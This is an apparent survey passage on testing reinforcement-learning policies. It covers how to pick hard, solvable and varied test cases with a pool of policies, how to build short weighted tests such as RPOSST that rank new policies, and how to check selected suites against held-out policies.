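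Suppose a cell holds a case that three of the five policies fail. Only a candidate that at least four policies fail will replace it, because the existing case stays in a tie. If the cell is empty, a candidate enters the suite even if only one policy fails it, so the grid keeps some fairly easy cases for variety.

Betten and colleagues chose these two measures because they work in any game. But both depend on which policies are in the pool, so a team that adds or replaces policies has to rerun the cases and place them again.

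### Where the candidates come from

Betten and colleagues tried two generators. One is a genetic algorithm that produces new cases by mutating old ones. It begins by drawing ordinary starting states until the grid holds at least 100 cases. In each round, it picks 200 cases from the grid, favoring those with higher scores. It changes each field of the saved state with a probability of 10%, within limits meant to keep the state valid. The pool runs the mutated cases, and those that qualify go into the grid. Because the next round draws from the updated grid, the search moves towards cases that many policies fail.

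The other generator is MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang designed to find failures in a single policy. It uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many mutated inputs. MDPFuzz keeps a collection of cases and chooses which to mutate based on their sensitivity and freshness. Sensitivity is how much the total reward changes between a case and its mutated copy. Freshness is high when a run passes through a sequence of states unlike those in earlier runs. MDPFuzz measures freshness with Gaussian mixture models, which use earlier runs to estimate how probable a sequence of states is.

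*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) describes a new implementation of MDPFuzz, which the researchers tested on the four original tasks and three more. They compared it with random testing and with a version that lacks the freshness measure. In most cases, the version without the measure did better than the full one, even after they tried different settings for the full one. They concluded that the measure does not help find more failures.

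The measure also takes time to compute. According to *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, a run of M steps needs 1 + 2M probability calculations, or 2,001 for a run of 1,000 steps. Betten and colleagues used the original version of MDPFuzz, but a tester who wants candidates for the pool could reasonably start with the simpler version.

Quality-diversity search is a kind of evolutionary algorithm that returns many good solutions that differ from each other, instead of one best solution. It uses a grid during the search itself, which gave Betten and colleagues the idea for their grid. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues adapt it to policy testing in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, aiming to find many varied failures. Used as a generator for MPTCS, it could provide a wider range of candidate test cases to run on the pool. The pool would still be necessary,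 because variety in one policy's failures does not show whether other policies fail the same cases.

The pool can confirm that a case is solvable only if one of its policies passes. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) avoid this limitation in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* by searching for a sequence of actions that solves the task. When the search reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries other actions. The states where it has to turn back, called boundary states, mark dangerous situations. The tests start the policy near these states and check whether it escapes.

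This approach needs no other policies. If a test starts from a state on the successful sequence, the rest of the sequence is a known solution, at least in a simulator where the tester can repeat the random events. But the search does not show how many policies would fail from that state. A team with a pool of policies could use boundary states as candidate test cases and count a case as solvable if either the search or a policy in the pool succeeds.

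Much of the remaining work is running policies under changed conditions and recording what happens. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this that works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two widely used collections of environments for single-agent and multi-agent tasks. A tester could use it to run each pool policy on a candidate case, then add the difficulty score and the grid.

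### Results on four small games

Betten and colleagues tested the method on four games from MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. In Asterix, the player collects gold while dodging enemies. Breakout has a paddle and a wall of bricks. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and avoids fish and enemy submarines, and in Space Invaders, a spaceship shoots at approaching aliens.

For each game, more than 100 trained policies were ranked by average reward over 1,000 episodes. The best policy went into the pool, the second best into the held-out set, and so on alternately, which made the two groups about equally strong. The main comparison used 15 policies in the pool and 20 held-out policies.

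The researchers compared the pool with single-policy selection, which keeps cases that one particular policy fails and at least one other policy passes. Both methods selected from the same candidates. The genetic algorithm, guided by the pool, ran for 1,000 rounds, and MDPFuzz searched for failures of the best policy until it had found at least 20,000. The researchers then ran the selected cases on the held-out policies and repeated the whole comparison five times.

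| | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz: held-out failure rate, single-policy selection | 42.1% | 23.5% | 49.8% | 87.7% |
| MDPFuzz: increase with a pool of 15 | 5 points | 17 points | 11 points | 6 points |
| MDPFuzz: single-policy failures confirmed solvable | 74% | 63% | 89% | 38% |
| Genetic algorithm: increase with a pool of 15 | 23 points | 15 points | 14 points | 6 points |
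| Genetic algorithm: single-policy failures confirmed solvable | About 90% | 73% | 80% | 49% |

(The failure rates appear to leave out cases that nobody passed. In Breakout, those cases make up 37% of the MDPFuzz failures, so including them would have pushed the failure rate well above 23.5%.)

Selecting cases with the pool produced harder ones in every game and with both generators. It helped more when a single policy's failures were specific to that policy. In Breakout, a case that defeated the best policy defeated fewer than a quarter of the others, which left plenty of room for improvement. In Space Invaders, the cases that one policy failed already defeated 88% of the held-out policies, so a team that only wanted hard cases would gain little from running 15 policies on each candidate.

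That team would still need other policies to check whether the cases were solvable. In Space Invaders, 62% of the failures MDPFuzz found were cases that no policy in the pool passed. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of these cases are unsolvable, because the policies in the pool were strong. A tester who reported every failure as a weakness might therefore have included many situations that no policy could survive.

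The pool also helped more when it guided the search than when it only filtered the finished candidates. In Breakout, a genetic algorithm guided by a single policy produced cases that about 25% of the held-out policies failed. When the pool guided the search, the failure rate was 44% with single-policy selection and about 59% when the pool also selected the cases. Filtering the MDPFuzz failures with the same pool gave a rate of only about 41%.

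Part of that last difference may come from the generators. But a filter can only select from the cases it receives, and MDPFuzz had searched only for failures of one policy.

### How many policies to use

If the pool of policies is small, discarding every case that all of them fail also removes many solvable cases. Suppose each policy independently has a 10% chance of passing a hard but solvable case. The chance that all m policies fail it is 0.9^m.

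| Policies in the pool | Highest possible score | Chance of discarding the case | Runs needed for 20,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 81% | 40,000 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 59% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 35% | 200,000 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 21% | 300,000 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 12% | 400,000 |

The tester would need 29 policies to bring the chance of losing the case below 5%. With 15 policies, the tester would discard a case 74% of the time if each policy had only a 2% chance of passing it. The method is therefore most likely to lose the hardest solvable cases.

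These figures assume that the policies succeed or fail independently. If they all share a behavior that makes the case impossible for them, adding more policies of the same kind will not help.

Pool size also affects how hard the selected cases are. If a fraction f of all policies fails a case, the chance that it gets the highest possible score from m independent policies is

m × f^(m−1) × (1 − f)

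A case is most likely to reach the top score when f, the fraction of all policies that fail it, equals (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of policies used to test it. With two policies, that fraction is one half. A case that 90% of all policies fail then has only an 18% chance of the top score, because both policies usually fail it and the method discards it. With 15 policies, the same case has a 34% chance, while a case that half of all policies fail has almost no chance.

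Betten and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm with pools of 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15 and 20 policies, and larger pools produced harder cases in all four games. Each added policy requires the same number of extra runs, but the gains shrank as the pool grew, roughly in line with the increases in the highest possible score. Adding a policy to a pool of m raises that score by 1/(m(m + 1)), which is 0.033 for the sixth policy and 0.003 for the twentieth.

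Cases selected with two policies were not always harder than cases selected with one. The comparison was uneven because the single-policy method could use any of 19 other policies to confirm that a case was solvable, while the two-policy method could use only its own two. The single-policy results therefore relied on 20 policies, and a tester with only two should not expect to match them.

Selecting the cases took little computation compared with training the policies. The genetic algorithm generated 200,000 mutated cases over 1,000 rounds, and running each case on a pool of 15 policies takes 3 million runs. If each run stops after ten steps, that is at most 30 million simulator steps. Training one policy took 200 million steps, so training 15 took 3 billion. A team that already has 20 suitable policies therefore has little reason to use only five, unless its simulator is slow or its test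 cases are long.

The choice of policies for the pool also matters. Adding five policies that fail every case to a pool of 15 would raise the scores but leave their order unchanged, so the main drawback would be a third more runs. Near-copies can do more harm because they can change the order. If six of the 15 policies behave almost identically, a case that only those six fail scores 0.40, while a case that five different policies fail scores only 0.33. Betten and colleagues call for distinct policies, but their evidence that the policies differed is mainly the variation in average reward. A tester can check more directly by comparing which candidate cases each policy fails.

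### Cases that no policy passes

The discarded cases may include the most interesting ones, so it makes sense to keep them in a separate list and look for solutions another way. For short test cases, a computer can sometimes try every sequence of actions. Breakout in MinAtar has three actions and no random events, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-step sequences. By saving the state at each branch, the tester can explore them all in fewer than 90,000 simulator steps. If any sequence survives, the case is solvable even though the entire pool failed it; otherwise, it is certainly unsolvable.

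Six actions would give about 60 million sequences. A fast simulator could still run that many for one case, but not for thousands. The search can stop at the first solution and merge sequences that lead to the same state. For longer tests, a search like the one by Tappler and colleagues is more practical, although failing to find a solution would not prove that none exists.

A case can be unfair even if one policy passes it. Suppose an enemy is about to appear at a random position, which the key determines but the policies cannot predict. Fourteen of 15 policies happen to move there and lose, while the last is elsewhere and survives. The case gets the highest possible score, 0.93, although the 14 policies made no mistake. Rerunning the same starting state with several different keys would reveal this, because most of the failures would disappear. Requiring at least two policies to pass would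 also remove some of these cases, but it would discard more of the hard cases that are fair.

### How the grid affects variety

To measure the effect of the grid, Betten and colleagues compared it with simply keeping the 2,500 cases with the highest difficulty scores. Both methods used a pool of 15 policies. The researchers ran the held-out policies on the resulting suites and counted the distinct observations they encountered per test case.

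| Game | 2,500 highest scores | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

The grid increased the number about 13-fold in Space Invaders and by a little over 40% in Asterix and Seaquest. The very low figure for the highest-scoring Space Invaders cases suggests that many were nearly identical or ended almost immediately.

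In Breakout, the grid reduced the number by 15%. Betten and colleagues suggest that the two axes may not describe the differences between Breakout cases well, or that the highest-scoring cases were already varied. Breakout is also the simplest of the four games, which may limit how varied its cases can be.

In Asterix, the 2,500 highest-scoring cases had a failure rate of 95%, but a single held-out policy accounted for 91% of all the passes. If the 95% is the average over the 20 policies, that one policy passed about nine in ten cases, while the others failed more than 99% of them. The cases then all test much the same thing, so a new policy would probably pass nearly all of them or nearly none, and the team would learn about only one weakness.

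With the grid, the passes in Asterix were spread almost evenly over the held-out policies, which suggests that the cases covered several different weaknesses. The grid helped less in Seaquest, where a few policies still earned most of the passes. Betten and colleagues measured the spread with entropy, which would be about 3.0 if all 20 policies had equal shares. The grid suite in Seaquest reached 1.6, the value it would have if five policies had split all the passes equally.

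The number of distinct observations measures variety only indirectly, because two cases can look different on screen and still reveal the same mistake, such as reacting too late to an enemy from the left. The grid has the same limitation, because its axes measure how much the policies' observations differ and how confident the policies are, not why they fail. In a driving task, a tester could use axes closer to the causes of failure, such as the car's speed and the sharpness of the next turn.

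### How the set-up limits the results

A policy failed if the game ended within ten steps, so the experiments cover only immediate dangers. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine has to rescue divers to refill its oxygen. A policy that ignored its oxygen would pass any test that started with enough for more than ten steps, as long as it avoided enemies. The time limit also weakens the term "confirmed solvable", because a policy passes if it survives ten steps, even if it has no way to survive the eleventh. Raising the limit to 100 steps would catch slower failures, but the selection could take up to ten times as many simulator steps.

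All the policies also came from the same PPO training script, so the held-out results show only that the cases are hard for other policies trained the same way. The cases may not be hard for policies from another algorithm, since failure rates in the relay tests by Lan and colleagues depended heavily on which algorithms had produced the two policies. A more demanding check would be to select cases with PPO policies and run them on held-out policies from a different algorithm, such as SAC.

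The pool and the held-out set both contained only strong policies. That makes sense for the pool, since strong policies are better at confirming that a case is solvable, but it leaves an important use of the method untested in the held-out set. Betten and colleagues suggest that a reusable suite could help a team find common weaknesses early in development, when policies are still weak. But a weak policy might fail nearly every case, and the team would then learn little about what to fix first. Running the suites on checkpoints from different stages of training would have shown whether the suites are useful early in development.

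Four small games with fast simulators are also a narrow basis for recommending the method elsewhere. This is a common problem in the field. *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, a review by Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed of 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, lists the lack of validation in real-world applications among the main gaps.

The held-out failure rates in the experiments are averages over 20 policies, so a particular new policy may still pass a case with a high difficulty score. Very hard cases are also of limited use for choosing between good policies. In Space Invaders, the held-out policies failed about 94% of the cases selected using the pool, so even a clearly better policy might pass only a few more than its rivals. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) selects cases for how accurately they rank policies instead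 of for difficulty.

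## Building a small test that ranks new policies

A team that keeps training policies has to decide repeatedly which one to use. In a racing game with 46 test opponents and 20 races against each, the full test takes 920 races for every new policy. With two well-chosen opponents, it would take 40. Morrill and colleagues at Sony AI developed RPOSST (robust population optimization for a small set of test cases), a method that uses the results of earlier policies to choose such test cases.

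The method returns a few cases and a weight for each. A new policy's short score is the weighted average of its results on those cases, and it should be close to the policy's score on the full set.

### Difficult cases and discriminating cases

The hardest cases often rank policies poorly. A case that every policy fails lowers all the scores equally and leaves the order unchanged. When results are pass or fail, a case separates two policies only if one passes and the other fails, so a case that f of m policies fail separates f(m − f) pairs. Fifteen policies form 105 pairs. A case with the highest possible difficulty score, which 14 of the 15 policies fail, separates only 14 pairs, while a case that seven policies fail separates 56.

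A good ranking case separates many pairs of policies and orders the policies in each pair as the full test would. If seven policies fail a case because of an unlucky random event, the case still separates 56 pairs, but in an arbitrary order. A good case also separates the policies that the team is choosing between. If the better half of the pool passes a case and the weaker half fails it, the case does not help the team pick the best policy from the better half.

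### An example with five cases

A poster by Morrill and colleagues uses five policies, numbered from weakest to strongest, to illustrate the problem. Each policy beats all the weaker ones and also serves as a test opponent, labeled C1 to C5. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

| | Against C1 | Against C2 | Against C3 | Against C4 | Against C5 | Full score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
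| Policy 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Policy 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Policy 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Policy 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The next table gives the scores from four short tests and the largest difference from the full score.

| Short test | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
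| C5 alone | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| C3 alone | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C2 and C4, equal weights | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C1, C3 and C5, weights 4/15, 7/15 and 4/15 | −0.73 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.07 |

C5 is the hardest opponent and makes the worst test. It gives policy 4 a score of −1, compared with a full score of 0.4, and does not distinguish between the four weaker policies. C3, which is of medium difficulty, makes a better test but still gives policies 4 and 5 the same score. Using equal weights in the three-case test would raise its largest error from 0.07 to 0.13.

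The two-case test already ranks all five policies correctly, so the third case only makes the scores more accurate. More accurate scores still help with ranking in general, because if no score is off by more than e, the short test cannot reverse the order of two policies whose full scores differ by more than 2e.

### How RPOSST chooses the cases

RPOSST starts from a table like the first one, with the result of every pool policy on every candidate case. Let A(i, j) be the result of policy j on case i, w(i) the weight of the case in the short test and v(i) its weight in the full test. The loss for policy j is the difference between its two scores:

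loss(j) = | Σ w(i) A(i, j) − Σ v(i) A(i, j) |

Both sets of weights add up to one, and w(i) is zero for every case outside the short test.

The full weights can change after the team has built the test. For example, a game's designers may decide that leaving the track should count more heavily. The tester can therefore supply several versions of v, and RPOSST looks for a short test that is accurate for all of them. But the short test gives each policy only one score, so if two versions of the full test score a policy 0.4 apart, the short score must be off by at least 0.2 on one of them.

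The search for cases and weights takes the form of a game between two players:

1. The first player proposes a small group of cases and their weights.
2. The algorithm draws N pairs at random, each consisting of a pool policy and a version of the full weights.
3. The second player keeps the k pairs with the largest loss.
4. The first player adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on those k pairs, and the next round begins.

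A test that does well in this game has k-of-N robustness, meaning it is accurate even for the policies it measures worst. Suppose a test badly mismeasures 5% of the pool. If k equals N, those policies make up only 5% of the average, and the test can look good despite them. If k = 1 and N = 100, the draw has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them, and the second player will pick one. The smaller k is relative to N, the more the test has to protect against the worst case.

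In their experiments, Morrill and colleagues used the limiting version, which averages the loss over the worst 1% of all pairs. The pool in the poker experiments described below had at most 48 pairs, so the worst 1% was the single worst pair.

The algorithm tunes the weights for every possible group of cases and returns the group with the lowest loss. With 46 candidates, there are 1,035 groups of two and 15,180 groups of three, but about 4 billion groups of ten. For longer tests, RPOSST can add cases in stages, though this may reduce accuracy. If only the largest error matters, a tester can skip the game and use an ordinary linear-programming solver, which finds the best weights for a given group exactly.

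### When the accuracy carries over to new policies

RPOSST's guarantee applies to the pool. As the number of rounds T grows, the loss of a test with m cases approaches the lowest that any test of that size can achieve. The gap shrinks at least as fast as √(m/T). The lowest achievable loss may still be large, so a tester should check the actual error on the pool before trusting the result.

The accuracy extends to a new policy if the policy behaves like a mixture of pool policies. One example is a policy that picks a pool policy at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Suppose it picks policy j with probability c(j), and that the short test overstates the score of policy j by e(j), which is negative if the test understates it. The error for the mixture is then the average of the individual errors, which can't be larger than the largest of them:

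| Σ c(j) e(j) | ≤ max | e(j) |

The small test can badly misjudge a new kind of policy. In the five-case example, a policy that beats C2 and C4 but loses to the other three would get a perfect score of 1 on the test with C2 and C4, but a full score of −0.2. The error of 1.2 is six times the largest error on the pool. No mixture of the five policies behaves like this, because the only one that beats C4 also beats C3.

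A policy that does better on some case than every pool policy is not a mixture either. The short test may still measure it well. For instance, a policy that beats all five opponents scores 1 on the full test and on any short one. But teams train new policies to improve on the old ones, so the guarantee often won't cover the policies they care about most. The guarantee doesn't apply if a new policy's result on any short-test case is outside the range of the pool's results on that case, and it may not apply even if every result is inside the range.

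If a policy's result on every case is within δ of a mixture's, its short and full scores each differ from the mixture's by at most δ, so the error is at most 2δ larger. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general bound of this kind and proves that the worst error over all mixtures occurs at a pool member.

Their experiments show how much the condition can matter. They estimated how often a simulated car crashes when another car cuts in front of it. Each scenario specifies the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The researchers optimised a set of ten weighted scenarios for a pool of four rule-based driver models, and the largest error on the pool was 0.149 crashes per thousand cut-ins. They then created 1,000 mixtures of the four models, and none had a larger error.

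For three other cars, which used the same type of driver model with different settings, the average errors with ten scenarios were 0.61, 0.38 and 0.20 per thousand. All three are above the limit for mixtures. The comparison isn't exact, because for these cars the researchers chose the scenarios partly to reduce the error from departures. But it suggests that changing a few settings can take a policy outside the mixtures.

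The short test was still far more accurate than the alternatives. Its errors were 20% to 31% of the true crash rates, compared with 97% to 116% for ten scenarios spread evenly over the possible distances and speeds. Ten scenarios drawn from ordinary traffic would usually contain no crash. Li and colleagues found that most of the selected scenarios were close to the conditions in which the pool models start to crash, where the models disagree. Only a few were in safe, common conditions, and those received large weights.

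### Which policies to include in the pool

Morrill and colleagues recommend a pool with both skilled and unskilled policies, such as checkpoints from different stages of training. Including very skilled and very unskilled policies widens the range of mixtures. Checkpoints also have the same architecture and training method as the policies the team will later want to test.

The five-case example shows what can go wrong when the pool contains only strong policies. Policies 3, 4 and 5 all beat both C1 and C2, so swapping one opponent for the other doesn't change their results. On these three policies, a test with C1 and C4 looks as accurate as one with C2 and C4, since both have a largest error of 0.2. But the test with C1 and C4 has an error of 0.4 on policy 2, and it ranks policies 2 and 3 as equal.

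This differs from the pool that Betten and colleagues used to judge difficulty, which needed strong policies to confirm that cases were solvable. Only a limited number of weak policies are useful here too, because RPOSST concentrates on whichever policies it measures least accurately. Including a hopeless checkpoint can therefore make the test less accurate for plausible candidates. A few early checkpoints are probably enough. When the team changes its training method, it should add policies trained the new way and rebuild the test.

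### Experiments with racing and poker

Morrill and colleagues tried RPOSST on three games, using other players as the test cases:

- Racing Arrows is a toy game with a single move. A leader and a slightly faster follower each choose a direction. The leader wins if the two directions are close enough to block the follower, and otherwise the one who gets farther ahead wins.
- The poker data come from a yearly competition between computer programs, with 12 entrants in 2012 and 15 in 2017.
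- Gran Turismo 7 is a realistic racing simulator. The policies were 43 checkpoints from one training run and three of the game's built-in drivers.

In the main comparison, they held out a random 20% of the policies, built a two-case test from the rest and measured its error on the held-out ones. They repeated this 100 times. The full test had four versions, with weights ranging from equal to strongly favouring hard opponents. The simplest baseline chose the two equally weighted cases with the smallest average error on the pool. Other baselines minimised the largest error, also with equal weights, or picked the cases one at a time.

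| Game | Policies | RPOSST on the held-out policies |
|---|---|---|
| Racing Arrows | 50 in each role | About as good as the best baseline, which minimised the largest error with equal weights |
| Poker, 2012 | 12 | Among the best methods |
| Poker, 2017 | 15 | Clearly the lowest error on the hardest policies to measure |
| Gran Turismo, wins only | 46 | Lower error than the baselines on the hardest policies to measure |
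| Gran Turismo, with a penalty for collisions | 43 | No clear difference between methods, and higher errors for all of them |

Protecting against the worst case generally helped, since the baseline that minimised the average error tended to do worst. The benefit of RPOSST over the better baselines is less certain. In the 2017 poker data and in Gran Turismo, this benefit was clearest on the four worst combinations of a held-out policy and a version of the full test. Each policy appears in four combinations, so much of the gain could come from one policy per split. The differences were also usually smaller with one or three test cases, or with more policies held out.

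The study plots the held-out errors but does not list them. The error scale for Gran Turismo runs to 0.4, and win rates range only from 0 to 1, which suggests that a two-case test can be far off for an individual policy.

A larger Racing Arrows experiment used only 20 of 500 policies to build tests of up to three cases, then applied those tests to the other 480, which is closer to how a team would use them. RPOSST was almost always among the best methods there too.

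### The two opponents in Gran Turismo

In Gran Turismo, RPOSST chose the same two opponents, numbers 16 and 41, in 90 of the 100 splits. The average-error baseline never chose any pair more than five times. A stable choice makes it easier to compare scores over time.

Morrill and colleagues also report each policy's win rate against these two opponents, and the results show why one opponent is not enough. Five policies won all 20 races against opponent 16, but their win rates against opponent 41 ranged from 25% to 100%. Opponent 16 mainly separates the weakest policies from the rest, and opponent 41 is a closer match for the strong ones.

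With equal weights, the best scores are 100% for a built-in driver with an overpowered car, 97.5% for policy 29 and 92.5% for policy 43. The same three rank highest against the full set of 46 opponents. However, two more policies score 90%, one win fewer than policy 43 in 40 races, so a rerun could easily change third place.

RPOSST ignores this noise and treats the results in its table as exact. At a win rate of 50%, the standard error is under 2 points for 920 races and about 8 points for 40. A team could run 200 races against each of the two opponents, which would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points and still take fewer than half the races of the full test.

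The Gran Turismo results also provide little evidence about policies from a new training run. The checkpoints were mostly 75 epochs (rounds of training) apart, and nearly every held-out checkpoint had a direct neighbour in the pool. Since changing only the seed can change how a policy behaves, a better check would hold out a whole training run. The poker programs came from different entrants, so they are a harder test in this respect, but each split held out only two or three of them.

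The savings depend on how many new policies the team expects. Racing all 46 policies against each other takes about 20,700 races. A 40-race test saves 880 races per new policy, so a team that had to produce the whole table from scratch would break even after 24 new policies.

### Short tests for a system that keeps changing

A random split mixes old and new policies, but in practice a test has to measure policies that don't exist yet. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) splits its data by time instead. The paper studies a language-model agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. The paper builds short tests from 287 runs and checks them on the next 287, which include changes to the agent's models, prompts and tools.

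The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for several ways of choosing questions. One sorts the questions by difficulty, cuts the list into equal parts and takes the middle question from each. Another groups questions that the same earlier runs passed and failed, takes the most typical question from each group and weights it by the group's size. Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the current run's results so far.

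| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 10.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Spread over difficulty | 8.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| One from each group with similar results | 6.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Adaptive, one measure of ability | 10.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

A more flexible adaptive method, which allows for several kinds of ability, reduced the error to 2.0 points with 100 questions and 1.0 with 200.

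The best method depends on the length of the test. With ten questions, grouping questions by results gave a rank correlation of 0.82 with the full test (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.59 for spreading them over difficulty and 0.56 for choosing them at random. With 200 questions, grouping was worse than random choice. For tests as short as those from RPOSST, knowing which policies pass a case therefore seems more useful than knowing only its difficulty, although the 0.82 comes from a single set of questions.

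She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions whose outcome rarely changed. When the agent answered about half of the questions, the average error was 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 when those questions were chosen at random. Yet reusing old results ranked the runs slightly better, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.97, probably because outdated results shift the scores of all current runs by similar amounts, which barely changes their order. A team that only needs a ranking can therefore accept less accurate scores.

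The test for everyday use has a fixed set of questions that range in difficulty, although the flexible adaptive method was more accurate. Every version of the agent answers the same questions, so developers can see which results changed, and the questions can run in parallel. Without any new calibration, a 200-question test of this kind had an average error of 1.5 points on five other families of agents, compared with 1.9 for random questions. A test built from one day's 14 runs was about as accurate as one built from four weeks of runs.

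The study recommends rebuilding the test after major changes to the agent and periodically running the full test to measure the error. It does not measure how often a short test would miss a version that had become worse, which a team needs to know before deciding on a release.

### Deciding how many runs each policy needs

Robot experiments are slow, and *AnyRank* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge a policy by 20 to 30 runs on hardware. With 25 runs, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, it takes about 200 runs of each policy to reliably tell one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

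Several recent methods reduce the number of test runs by adjusting it as results come in. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two policies and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistics have to account for repeated checking, because a tester who stops when a difference first looks significant will too often declare a winner by chance. *AnyRank* extends the idea to ranking many policies and gives more runs to pairs that are hard to tell apart. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, found that testers can tell policies apart sooner when they record how far each one got with the task instead of only whether it succeeded.

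These methods decide how many runs to make, while RPOSST decides which cases to run, so a team could use both. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) models the performance of all policies on all tasks together, so a result for one policy can inform the prediction for another. It uses the task descriptions to recognise similar tasks, then picks the runs that should provide the most information for the effort they take. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also chooses conditions during testing and reports needing at least 20% to 40% fewer runs than random testing.

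*RACE* (2026) shortlists checkpoints without running them, by scoring them on a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, and leaves the final choice to real runs. A short weighted test can also produce a shortlist. In the Gran Turismo example, testing 46 new policies against two opponents takes 1,840 races, and giving the best five the full test takes another 4,600. The total is about 15% of the 42,320 races needed to give all 46 the full test. If the finalists fail only rarely, the team will still need a method such as the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues to compare their reliability.

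## Checking whether the cases reveal real weaknesses

A team can build a suite that most of its pool fails and still learn nothing about a new policy. Suppose every policy has an independent 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 candidate cases, so that no case is harder than any other. The tester runs a pool of five policies and keeps the cases that three or four of them fail. The chance that a case gets through is

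10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.0081 + 0.00045 = 0.00855

About nine cases remain. The pool fails at least 60% of its runs on these cases only because the tester kept the ones where that happened. A new policy still fails 10% of its runs on them.

A larger pool makes this selection effect much weaker. Of 20,000 candidates of this kind, about 171 would pass the filter of three or four failures out of five. Requiring at least nine failures out of 15, the same 60% minimum, would reduce the expected number to 0.06.

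Real candidates usually include some hard cases. Suppose every policy has a 60% chance of failing each of 20 hard cases and a 10% chance of failing each of the other 980. On average, the pool of five would then select about 12 hard cases and 8 ordinary ones. The pool would fail 65% of its runs on these 20 cases, and a new policy would fail 40%. The new policy's failure rate is much lower than the pool's but well above the 11% expected across all 1,000 candidates, so the suite is still useful.

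Running the pool again does not always expose the problem. If the failures came from random events during the runs, the pool's failure rate on the nine cases will return to about 10% in new runs with different randomness. But if the tester fixed the randomness and each policy failed because of its own habits, the pool will fail the same cases again. The tester then needs policies that had no part in the selection.

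### The checks in order

1. Run held-out policies on the suite and on random cases. Some should come from separate training runs with the pool's algorithm and some from a different algorithm.
2. Compare the suite with random testing and with a search aimed at the policy under test, giving each the same amount of computation.
3. Inspect the cases that the policy under test failed and decide whether each could arise in use.
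4. Plant known faults in policies and see whether the suite detects them.

The check with held-out policies comes first because a bad result makes the other checks unnecessary. If those policies fail the suite's cases no more often than they fail random cases, the team needs a new suite. Planting faults comes last because it can require a lot of training.

### Running held-out policies

The tester should set aside some policies before generating any cases, and should hold out whole training runs instead of single checkpoints. If the held-out policies were trained with the same algorithm as the pool, testing them cannot show whether the cases are hard for policies trained with a different one. The PPO suites of Betten and colleagues have this limitation.

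The right comparison is between the held-out policies' failure rates on the suite and on random cases. The pool's own failure rate on the suite is a poor benchmark because selection inflates it. The made-up results below show how to interpret the comparison.

| Pool on the suite | Held-out, same algorithm, on the suite | Held-out, other algorithm, on the suite | All held-out policies on random cases | Likely explanation |
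|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 55% | 5% | The cases are hard for many kinds of policy |
| 65% | 60% | 6% | 5% | The weakness is specific to the pool's algorithm |
| 65% | 40% | 38% | 11% | The suite mixes hard cases with chance selections |
| 65% | 10% | 10% | 10% | The pool failed these cases by chance |

The number of held-out policies limits the precision of these averages. In the relay tests by Lan and colleagues, failure rates among SAC policies on Humanoid had a spread of about 34 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation between policies, the standard error is about 15 points for an average over five policies and about 8 points for an average over 20. Running more cases per policy does not remove this uncertainty.

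A tester who changes the suite after seeing results on the held-out policies has used those policies to select cases. The final suite then needs to be checked on a new group of held-out policies.

Selection also makes a suite unfair to the policies used to build it. In the example with nine cases, a pool policy fails about 61% of the suite on average, while an equally good new policy fails 10%. Language benchmarks have the same problem. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter out the easy questions from four datasets. Stronger filter models left harder questions. On one dataset, most models answered 80% to 90% of the original questions correctly, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest filter. However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of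 filter, and nearly every model fell several places when it was used as the filter itself. The filters also favoured questions whose correct answer human annotators disagreed about. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several models might reduce the unfairness, but not the excess of disputed questions. They recommend against measuring a set's difficulty with the model used to create it.

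### Evidence that failures transfer

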